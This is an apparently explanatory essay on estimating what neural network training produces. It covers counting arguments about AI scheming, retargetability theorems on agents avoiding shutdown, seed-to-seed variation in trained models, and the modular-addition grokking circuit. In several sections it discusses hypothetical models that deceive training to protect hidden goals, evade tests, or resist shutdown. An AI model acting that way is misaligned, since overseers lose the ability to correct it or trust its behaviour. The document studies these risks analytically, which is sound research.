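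The pressure Carlsmith describes comes from the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Suppose a network can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and a schemer uses ten of them to work out that it should do well in training. That leaves it 0.1 per cent less computation for earning reward. A schemer's goal might be simpler and so need fewer parameters, but Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001 per cent of a very large network's parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than the simpler goal helps it, though he calls this a toy calculation and doesn't know how well it applies to real systems.

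Carlsmith is persuaded instead by what he calls the hazy counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly in training, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. The number of goals still matters in this argument. For example, a model could also score highly because it wants its developers to get pay rises, but Carlsmith gives that possibility little weight because so few goals lead to it. He admits that the argument is informal, and he wonders whether scheming seems plausible to him partly because people around him discuss it so much.

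His overall estimate is about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat more capable than a human, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and is trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks. A substantial part of that figure rests on something like the counting argument, but he doesn't calculate it by counting possible goals.

### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A network overfits when it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, a network must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can do almost anything outside the training set. By the parody's reasoning, there are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

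They apply this to a network that learned to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the examples perfectly. If all these functions were equally likely, the network would on average get about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million remaining sums right. Real networks trained on this problem do generalise, even though networks can also represent bad solutions, which researchers have deliberately trained some to learn. Gradient descent evidently does not choose among the functions with equal probability.

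The parody refutes the step from 3 to 4, at least when the things counted are functions. It doesn't refute the first three premises, because there may still be more schemer-like goals than other goals that fit the training.

Belrose and Pope think the parody also defeats the hazy argument, since there are "lots of ways" to overfit as well. Carlsmith replied that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had evidence about neural networks. People who spread their confidence over several possibilities will often give substantial weight to one that turns out false. If Bob goes golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, a guess based on the number of venues would have been wrong, but we learn little from this about where he will eat.

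Anyone who uses the success of neural networks as evidence against scheming has to name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on old and new data is not obviously such a property, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity may not be one either, if schemers can have simpler goals. The hazy argument therefore remains a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it doesn't establish how much weight counts as "substantial". Belrose and Pope object that it still assumes, though less openly, something close to equal probabilities.

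### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule of giving every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Belrose and Pope argue that it seems reliable for coins and dice only because people design them to land on each side equally often. Elsewhere, its answers depend on how one divides up the outcomes. One can give any event a probability of 50 per cent by dividing the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

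A standard example is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies to AI. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how one draws it:

- Choosing both endpoints at random on the circle gives 1/3.
- Choosing a random point on a radius, and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius, gives 1/2.
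- Choosing a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint gives 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something. Without knowing how somebody draws the chord, one cannot say which answer is right.

Goals raise the same problem. Suppose that 100 goals fit some training, 97 of them schemers' goals and one for each of Carlsmith's other three kinds of model. Equal probabilities for the goals make scheming 97 per cent likely. Equal probabilities for the four kinds of model make it 25 per cent likely, and equal probabilities for "schemer" and "not a schemer" make it 50 per cent likely. (Carlsmith's own 25 per cent is a judgement and does not come from a division like this.)

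The philosopher Michael Huemer would rescue the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most basic in the explanation. If a network's goal explains its behaviour, one could then spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, which would save the argument about scheming without also predicting that networks overfit. Belrose and Pope reply that this would require a network with something like a slot for its goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. They doubt that training produces such networks, because keeping the machinery general enough to pursue any goal is inefficient. In their view, attributing a goal to a system is usually just a way of summarising its behaviour.

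They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With more search, it would probably find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre constantly and never operating, but it would not necessarily blackmail the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits.

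Carlsmith answered that goals explain some behaviour. A person books a flight to New York because she wants to go there and knows that the flight will take her. If future systems plan as people do, their goals will explain their actions in the same way. This is a fair objection to treating every goal as a summary of behaviour, but it does not justify assigning equal probabilities to all possible goals. Even if a network has a goal slot, the probability of each goal depends on how training fills that slot.

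A reader of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* tried to get around this problem by suggesting that almost any reasonable probability distribution over minds would give friendly ones a tiny share. The post's author replied that perhaps only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how developers actually train systems.

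### Functions and algorithms

Evan Hubinger had a different objection to the parody. He argued that it should count implementations rather than functions, because a function can be implemented in many ways.

Suppose a program has 100 bits and must fit some points that lie on a straight line. Computing the line takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can hold anything without affecting the output. Memorising the points takes 60 bits, and the other 40 determine what the program does everywhere else. There are therefore up to 2⁴⁰ functions that memorise the points and only one that is the line. But 2⁸⁰ programs compute the line and only 2⁴⁰ memorise the points, so programs that compute the line are about a trillion times more common. Counting programs therefore predicts that a randomly chosen program that fits the points will generalise, so the parody does not refute counting arguments that count programs.

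Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explains how the corrected count could still favour schemers. A program that would scheme for any goal doesn't need to specify a particular one, as a helpful model must. If a helpful model needs 20 particular bits to specify its goal and a schemer works with any setting of those bits, there are about a million schemers for every helpful model. But if scheming also takes 30 bits of extra machinery, there are about a thousand helpful models for every schemer. Byrnes argues that a powerful AI would already be able to plan and deceive, so scheming might require few extra bits. He accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against schemers if training favours fast programs.

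Readers of the essay also argued about CoinRun. When the coin was moved in 2 per cent of training levels, agents learned to seek it fairly reliably, even though astronomically many strange goals also fit those levels. This is a good reason to distrust a simple count of goals for systems of that kind. Byrnes replied that a CoinRun agent cannot scheme, so it can earn full reward only with goals closely tied to the coin. A system that can scheme might earn full reward with almost any long-term goal. The CoinRun result therefore does not show what would happen with a much more capable system.

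Belrose rejected the move from functions to programs. Counting programs by their length comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out, and she saw no reason to expect gradient descent to behave like it. Hubinger said that he was using Solomonoff induction only to expose the mistake in the parody and that his point did not depend on it. For a neural network, the natural things to count are parameter settings. Belrose answered that the claim that more settings produce schemers than helpful models could easily be false, and that she had seen no argument establishing it. She suggested using a Gaussian process, the kind of approximation that Mingard and colleagues used for image networks. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level calculations to something like deception.

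This exchange weakens premise 3. The premise looked obvious when the argument counted goals or functions, but when the argument counts parameter settings, it is an empirical claim that nobody has tested. Even if it were true, gradient descent might reach some settings much more often than others.

Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, concluded that the counting argument provides roughly zero evidence for scheming. He complained more broadly that people have drawn confident conclusions about AI without studying what real training favours. For example, researchers described reinforcement learning as maximising reward long before anyone could have examined the inductive biases of today's large language models. He presented his criticism as removing a common argument for expecting scheming, not as proof that scheming cannot happen. He also limited it to large models that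 are pretrained and then lightly fine-tuned on human feedback. When a reader asked about long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, Turner agreed that it could be dangerous, because developers who train for agency may well get agency.

Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting the counting argument cannot justify such a low figure. They also offer some evidence about inductive bias. For instance, they argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but they describe it only briefly, and it would have to be very strong to support a probability that low.

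### Orbits and retargetability

Some counts come with proofs. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, begin with a simplified version of the game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the outcome with the highest value. There are six possible orders:

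| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

These six assignments form an orbit, the set of all assignments produced by rearranging the same values. Four of the six lead the agent to survive. Each assignment that favours the ghost can be turned into two that favour survival, one by swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's and the other by swapping it with the apple's.

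Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if rearranging its inputs in this way changes its choice. More exactly, a procedure is retargetable from outcomes *A* to outcomes *B* with multiplicity *n* if there are *n* rearrangements that meet three conditions:

- Each one turns any input that favours *A* into an input that favours *B*.
- Every rearranged input is still in the set of inputs under consideration.
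- No two of the resulting inputs are the same, even if they come from different starting inputs.

Each input that favours *A* then has *n* counterparts of its own that favour *B*, so every orbit contains at least *n* times as many inputs favouring *B* as favouring *A*. In Pac-Man, *n* is 2.

The theorem covers many decision procedures besides perfect maximisation, because the agent does not have to choose the best outcome. It does not cover an agent that goes to the ghost regardless of the values it receives. Turner and Tadepalli connect the result to power because staying alive keeps more outcomes available. Their "tendency" is a proportion of inputs, so converting it to a probability requires knowing how often each input occurs.

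### The theorem about shutdown

Training rules out many goals, so we may not learn much about a trained agent from a proportion of all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar therefore apply the theorem only to training-compatible goals. In their proof about shutdown, each rearrangement swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for a recurrent state, meaning a state the agent can keep returning to.

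The swap works because the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once. Let *r* be that reward and *q* the reward for the recurrent state. Let *V* be the agent's expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits counting for less. If shutdown is the best choice, then *r* is at least *qV*, so *r* is greater than *q* when *V* is greater than 1. After the swap, carrying on is worth at least *rV* and shutdown is worth *q*, so the agent carries on.

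The size of *V* depends on the discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Suppose that shutdown takes one step, while the recurrent state takes five steps to reach and four more for each return. Counting from the time of shutdown,

*V* = γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ ÷ (1 − γ⁴),

which is greater than 1 only if γ is above about 0.84. A more patient agent can therefore have more recurrent states that qualify for the swap, which raises *n*.

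The conclusion that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown depends on the earlier assumptions that the agent learns a goal, that training draws this goal uniformly from the training-compatible set, that the discount factor is high enough, and that the agent cannot return to any state it visited in training. It also requires the agent to act optimally for its goal in the new state, the numbers of states and actions to be finite, and all rewards to be nonnegative.

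The swapped goals still fit the training if the agent could not reach the states involved at the time. Otherwise, a large reward in a state it could reach might have made its behaviour in training a poor choice.

The assumption about negative rewards strongly affects the result. Suppose that the agent can shut down or go to one of three states and stay there, and that γ is 0.8, so *V* is 5 for each state. If the four rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in any order, carrying on is always better, because even when shutdown gives 4, the agent can collect 3 repeatedly for a discounted total of 15. If the rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, shutdown is always better, because it gives −4 at worst, while carrying on gives −5 at best.

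### Adding a measure

With three qualifying recurrent states, *n* is 3, so at least three quarters of the reward assignments in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. (This leaves aside assignments that make the two options exactly equal.) Suppose that one of the four outcomes is worth 10 and the others nothing, with all other rewards fixed. There are four assignments, and only one of them favours shutdown. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown depends on how likely training is to produce each:

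| Where the reward of 10 is | Agent's choice | Probability if all are equal | Another possible set of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Shuts down | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| First recurrent state | Carries on | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Second recurrent state | Carries on | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Third recurrent state | Carries on | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Total for carrying on** | | **0.75** | **0.30** |

In both columns, three of the four goals favour carrying on, but the agent will probably shut down under the second set of probabilities.

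Unequal probabilities are quite plausible. The theorem treats a goal as a list with a separate reward for every state, so "reach the coin" counts the same as "reach the coin, except on this one screen, where the wall is worth more". A network is unlikely to learn these equally often, because the second requires it to represent the exception as well. Likewise, a network that learned to follow instructions in training might be much more likely to accept shutdown than to value some arbitrary state it has never seen.

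Equal probabilities are more than the conclusion needs, however. Suppose we know only that training makes a goal that favours shutdown at most *k* times as likely as any one of its *n* counterparts. The counterparts together are then at least *n*/*k* times as likely as the original goal. Since no two goals share a counterpart, it follows that

P(the agent avoids shutdown) ≥ *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*).

When *k* is 1, this gives Krakovna and Kramar's proportion. In the example, *n* is 3 and *k* is 7, so the guarantee is only 30 per cent. With the same *k*, a 90 per cent guarantee would require 63 qualifying states. A large enough count can support a high probability even when training is considerably biased, if someone can show how large the bias might be.

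Counting possible goals can show that many goals fit the training record and that most of these, under some way of listing them, would lead to behaviour the developers don't want. That is a good reason not to conclude from high reward alone that a system has learned the intended goal. But a count on its own doesn't show that training can produce every goal on the list, or that it is more likely to produce the more numerous kind.

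Comparing possible goals or assigning them probabilities requires a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each goal or group of goals receives. Carlsmith says in a footnote that "count" is a loose word for a measure because the space of possible goals seems infinite. The measure has to reflect what training does, and finding one that does takes a sample of training runs or a tested model of the process.

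## How far results differ between training runs

The most direct way to find out how often training produces a given result is to repeat the training and count the runs that produce it. Several groups have done this, and their results were very similar across runs on some measures but differed widely on others.

### What "path dependence" covers

Evan Hubinger described two extreme cases in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. If path dependence is high, runs of the same training process can produce very different models. A forecaster then has to follow training step by step, asking what a network must develop to become a given kind of model, how many changes that takes and how much each change improves performance. If path dependence is low, similar processes all reach essentially the same simple solution whatever happens early on, as an equilibrium explanation would require.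 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence and accepted that the two cases are ends of a continuum.

His evidence for high path dependence included copies of one language model that behaved differently after the same fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning set-ups that succeed with some random seeds and fail with others. For low path dependence, he cited Mingard and colleagues' finding that trained networks match random draws, and grokking, in which a network trains on arithmetic for a long time without learning the rule and then converges on an exact method.

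Carlsmith objects that the label "path dependence" bundles together distinct properties, which Hubinger and a co-author suspected, without proof, of being correlated. The result of training might depend on the starting parameters, on small changes to the training settings, or on the fact that training has to build a network gradually. One of these can hold without the others. In the two-cue model, the starting weights determine which cue the trained network uses, yet the spread of results is the same as if finished models had been drawn at random. Differences between seeds are compatible with what Mingard and colleagues found, because random draws also differ from one another. Grokking doesn't settle whether gradual building affects the result, since every run might reach the same method because each has to build it in the same order.

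Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes affects the result, and thinks scheming is more likely if it does. A model might become a schemer early and then protect its goal from further training. If the path didn't matter, training might turn an early schemer into a reward-seeker, which has less reasoning to do, or an early reward-seeker into a schemer, which can have a simpler goal.

The order of the data usually has a small direct effect. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, one example moves it a fraction *s* of the way towards 1, and another moves it the same fraction of the way towards −1. The parameter ends at −*s*² if the first example comes first and at *s*² if the second does. With *s* = 0.5 the results are −0.25 and 0.25, but with *s* = 0.01 they are −0.0001 and 0.0001. When the steps are small, the order matters much only if something amplifies the difference, such as a starting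 point near the boundary between two good solutions.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because an agent earns reward only for things it has tried. If an agent has one chance in 10,000 of finding a rewarding trick in each episode, and trains for 10,000 episodes, about 37 per cent of runs will never find it. Such a run gives little evidence about whether training would have favoured the trick if the agent had found it. A new seed usually changes the agent's random attempts, the starting parameters and the order of the data, so repeating a run with new seeds measures their combined effect. To separate the causes, researchers have to vary one and hold the others fixed.

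### One hundred copies of BERT

In the classic experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model far smaller than current ones, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On 9,815 new sentence pairs of the kind used in training, every copy answered between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent correctly. On average, two copies gave the same answer for 93.1 per cent of the sentence pairs.

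McCoy and colleagues then used pairs in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies scored from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19. They varied much less on passive sentences. Nearly every copy wrongly treated "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying that the senators helped the managers, and none scored above 4 per cent. Whether training gives consistent results therefore depends on which behaviour one measures, and the ordinary test score did not reveal these differences.

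The experiment does not show whether the classifier's starting weights or the order of the data mattered more, because both changed at once. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2020 comparison by Dodge and colleagues found that the two contributed equally to variation in performance. All 100 copies also began from the same pretrained BERT, so the experiment did not measure the effect of variation in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that the copies would differ even more if pretraining were repeated for each one.

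### When the outcome is settled

To find out how long early events go on mattering, one can copy a partly trained network and see whether the copies end up alike. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for *k* steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different order of images and different random alterations to them. They then mixed the two sets of final parameters, *W*₁ and *W*₂, in every proportion α between 0 and 1 and measured how much worse the mixtures were than the copies:

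barrier = max over α of *E*(α*W*₁ + (1 − α)*W*₂) − ½[*E*(*W*₁) + *E*(*W*₂)]

Here *E* is the network's error rate. Frankle and colleagues counted both copies as having reached the same region of parameter space if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. In that case, the region was already determined by step *k*.

When Frankle and colleagues copied the networks before any training, only the smallest passed this test. For the others, the worst mixtures did no better than guessing. But ResNet-20 passed when copied at step 2,000 or later, which is 3 per cent of the way through training, and the larger ResNet-50, which learned a harder set of images, passed when copied from 20 per cent onwards. Later copies have less time to drift apart, which could alone have produced this result. To check, they gave the copies of two networks a full training run no matter when the copies were made, and the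 barriers were indistinguishable from before.

"Settled" here is judged by errors on ordinary images, so the test could miss a difference that appears only in new situations. In the two-cue model, any mixture of a solution that follows the coin and one that follows the wall also fits the training examples, so the barrier between them is zero. In BERT, however, the barriers did reveal the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports Juneja and colleagues' finding that the copies that handled the misleading sentences relatively well lay in a separate region from those that failed on them.

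For a learned goal, researchers could skip the mixing and test behaviour directly. They could copy a CoinRun agent at several points in training, finish training each copy with a different seed, and then move the coin. If fresh runs sometimes seek the coin and sometimes ignore it, but copies made after some step all behave the same way, the goal was probably settled by that step.

### Replaying evolution

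Biologists use the same design on bacteria. Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* evolving in identical conditions and has frozen samples along the way. The experiment tests a small version of Stephen Jay Gould's 1989 argument that the history of life would turn out very differently if it could run again. After 15 years, cells in one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been plentiful in their surroundings all along. After 30 years, none of the other eleven had done so, according to *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018).

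The change may have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that was useful only in cells with certain earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* attributes some of the confusion in the debate to the use of "contingency" for both. Zachary Blount and colleagues distinguished between the two possibilities in 2008 by thawing samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation was merely rare, early and late samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. The later samples produced them more readily, so an earlier change in the population had raised the odds.

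The replays alone could not identify that change, and ten years later Leon and colleagues still described the earlier events that made citrate use more likely as not fully known. The replays also could not show how often a new population would come to use citrate, because every sample came from a population with the same history. The evidence for that rate comes from the twelve original populations. One of the twelve came to use citrate, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.2 to 38 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

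*Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that if each mutation had the same effect on fitness whatever came before it, later changes in evolution would not depend on earlier ones. In a neural network, the effect of an update does depend on earlier updates, but experiments are needed to find out how much this changes the final behaviour.

Replays also take less compute than full repeats. Finishing ten copies made 90 per cent of the way through training takes about as much compute as one full run. But if the outcome was settled before the copies were made, the copies will all have that outcome, even if ten runs from scratch would have differed widely.

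### Language models from different seeds

Researchers rarely repeat language-model pretraining in full because it is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Changing the random seed changed both the starting parameters and the order of the training text. Accuracy was similar across seeds at every size, except in two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. In those two runs, the loss jumped during training and the final scores were unusually low.

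Similar accuracy did not mean identical answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, where chance agreement is 25 per cent, two models with this κ would give the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, since all the models did no better than chance on several of the tests.

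The two unusual runs could be identified from statistics of their parameters long before their scores fell. Even so, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computation by stopping a bad run.

An average can also hide a split between two kinds of result. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The examples fitted both a grammatical rule and a word-order rule, much as the original CoinRun levels fitted two goals. On new sentences where the two rules gave different answers, a model would score 100 per cent if it always followed the grammatical rule and 0 if it always followed the word-order rule.

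The researchers trained 80 models per set-up, each with a different seed. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, and some scored 0. Three-layer models clustered around 70 per cent, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly. If 56 of the 80 six-layer models had scored 100 per cent and the other 24 had scored 0, their average would also have been 70 per cent, although no model would have scored close to that. Adding sentences whose structure favours the grammatical rule led more models to learn that rule, but some learned the other one even with the most favourable mixture.

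Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in networks trained to add. They trained 200 networks of each size on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly could not. Larger networks were more likely to succeed, and the chance rose fairly gradually once networks were big enough to succeed at all. Someone who trained only one network of each size could easily see a run of failures followed by a success and conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a certain size.

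### What a few runs can establish

The calculation that gave a limit of 26 per cent for ten CoinRun runs works for any trait that appears independently in each run with probability *p*. If none of 20 runs shows the trait, setting (1 − *p*)²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that they leave reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If none of 20 runs shows the trait, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of runs that would show it is about 14 per cent. The table gives this upper bound, calculated for other numbers of runs, and the chance of missing a trait that appears in one run in ten.

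| Runs, none with the trait | 95% upper bound on its rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.003% |
| 299 | 1% | Practically zero |

The bound means that if the rate were above 14 per cent, 20 runs would all lack the trait less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below 14 per cent, because a probability for the rate itself requires a prior. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely before the runs, the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below about 13 per cent.

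The calculation also assumes that researchers would recognise the trait. If their test detects it only half the time, the bound rises to about 28 per cent. This matters a great deal for scheming, because a scheming model tries to pass the test. The runs must also be independent samples of the process being studied. Fine-tuning one pretrained model 20 times can put a bound on how often the trait appears when that model is fine-tuned, but it provides only one sample of pretraining.

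For a quantity such as accuracy, researchers usually estimate the spread from the sample variance:

*s*² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² ÷ (*n* − 1)

One training run gives no estimate of the variation between runs, however many questions the model answers, because the sum of squared deviations and the divisor are both zero. A single large run can still prove that an outcome is possible. If the resulting model shows a trait, it is also doubtful that fewer than 5 per cent of such runs would produce that trait, but any rate from 5 to 100 per cent remains plausible.

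Three runs still give only a rough estimate of the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same training with different seeds. Their average scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Detecting the largest effect in the paper, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The spread also depended on the measure. All three models always reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of replies without the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent.

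Training a 27-billion-parameter Korean model to respond in a particular style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 0.57, 0.66 and 1.24 points in three runs with different seeds. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) therefore reports the effect as a range. The rate rose in all three runs, but this is modest evidence by itself, because three runs would all change in the same direction a quarter of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely.

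### When small runs can stand in for a large one

Developers who can do only one large training run may have to estimate the spread between runs from smaller models. In PolyPythias, this would have worked for some purposes, such as tracking the amount of linguistic information in the models' internal representations, which changed in very similar ways during training at all five sizes (average correlation 0.99). It would have worked badly for instability, because two of the ten largest runs were outliers but none of the 40 smaller runs was.

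A smaller model can greatly understate how much results differ between training runs of a larger one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. The standard deviation of the test-set error rate was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Part of each figure comes from the limited number of test questions, because a run can do better on those questions by chance without being better in general. With that part removed, the standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model's variance was about 100 times as great.

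Larger models can also vary less between training runs. Zhao and colleagues took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, randomised the parameters of their last layers, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models learned to answer in the required format and others did not. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all learned it, but they split in the same way when trained on fewer questions. All models of a given size started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment did not measure variation from pretraining. In the grammar experiment, by contrast, the split appeared only in models large enough to follow either rule consistently.

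Researchers can get more reliable evidence by repeating the training at several sizes and seeing how the distribution of results changes. If the share of runs that learn each rule is steady, or shifts smoothly with size, they have some basis for extending the trend to a larger model. They can test the trend by predicting the shares at a size they have left out. The large run itself is a weak check because it gives only one outcome. If one forecast puts the chance of that outcome at 60 per cent and another puts it at 90 per cent, seeing it once favours the second forecast by a factor of only 1.5.

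Even a smooth trend applies only to behaviour that the smaller models can produce, so a thousand CoinRun agents, which cannot scheme, would provide no evidence about the rate of scheming.

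## What the mechanisms inside a network explain

Developers who can afford only one large training run cannot count how often that training produces each result, but they can read every weight in the resulting network and repeat every intermediate calculation. Researchers can use this access to develop a mechanistic account, which describes the parts and steps by which a particular network formed or produces its behaviour.

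### Parts, activities and organisation

In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly bring about some change. One of their examples is how one nerve cell signals another. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the first cell, channels open and let in calcium, the cell releases a chemical, and the chemical binds to receptors on the second cell. The channels and receptors are entities, and opening and binding are activities. Organisation matters because the same parts arranged differently would not pass on the signal. Machamer and colleagues called a description of a mechanism with gaps a sketch.

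In a neural network, the entities might be single neurons (units that each compute one number) or larger groups of them. The activities are calculations, and the weights determine how the parts connect. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce some behaviour. To check a claim about what a part does, researchers intervene on it, as Woodward's test requires. The usual intervention is ablation, in which they remove the part or overwrite its output and see how the behaviour changes.

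How a finished network produces its behaviour is a different question from why training built that mechanism. In the two-cue model, the final weights of 0.2 for the coin and 0.4 for the wall fully explain why the character runs away from a coin on its left, but not why training ended at those weights. Runs that start at (0, 0) and (1, 2) both end there, so nobody could recover the starting weights from the finished model.

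### Addition on a circle

The best-studied mechanism in a trained network performs modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed size, much as three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that sums start again from zero at 113. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement on examples outside the training set is called grokking.

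Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the finished network used:

1. It places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these values for the two inputs to get the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*). For instance, cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
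3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the results.

The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency can give a wrong answer almost the same score as the correct one. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 55 + 71, frequency 14 gives a score of 1 to the correct answer, 13, and 0.998 to the wrong answer 21. If all five frequencies count equally, the total scores are 5 for 13 and about 1.4 for 21.

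Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance much worse. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Nanda and colleagues also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer with simple formulas, each built from waves of a single frequency, without changing the network's accuracy.

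### Following the mechanism through training

Once the researchers knew the five frequencies, they could go back to saved copies of the network and measure how far the mechanism had developed. They used two main measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only those five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

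For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples without using the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The general method was therefore forming before the test loss showed any progress. The test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost what it had memorised. The circuit's steady growth is evidence against an earlier suggestion that training moves randomly among solutions that fit the data until it reaches one that generalises.

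Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, seems to drive the change. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage complicated solutions).

Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. Their measures also depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers usually derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Such a measure can show how a known result came about, but somebody watching the first run would not have known what to measure.

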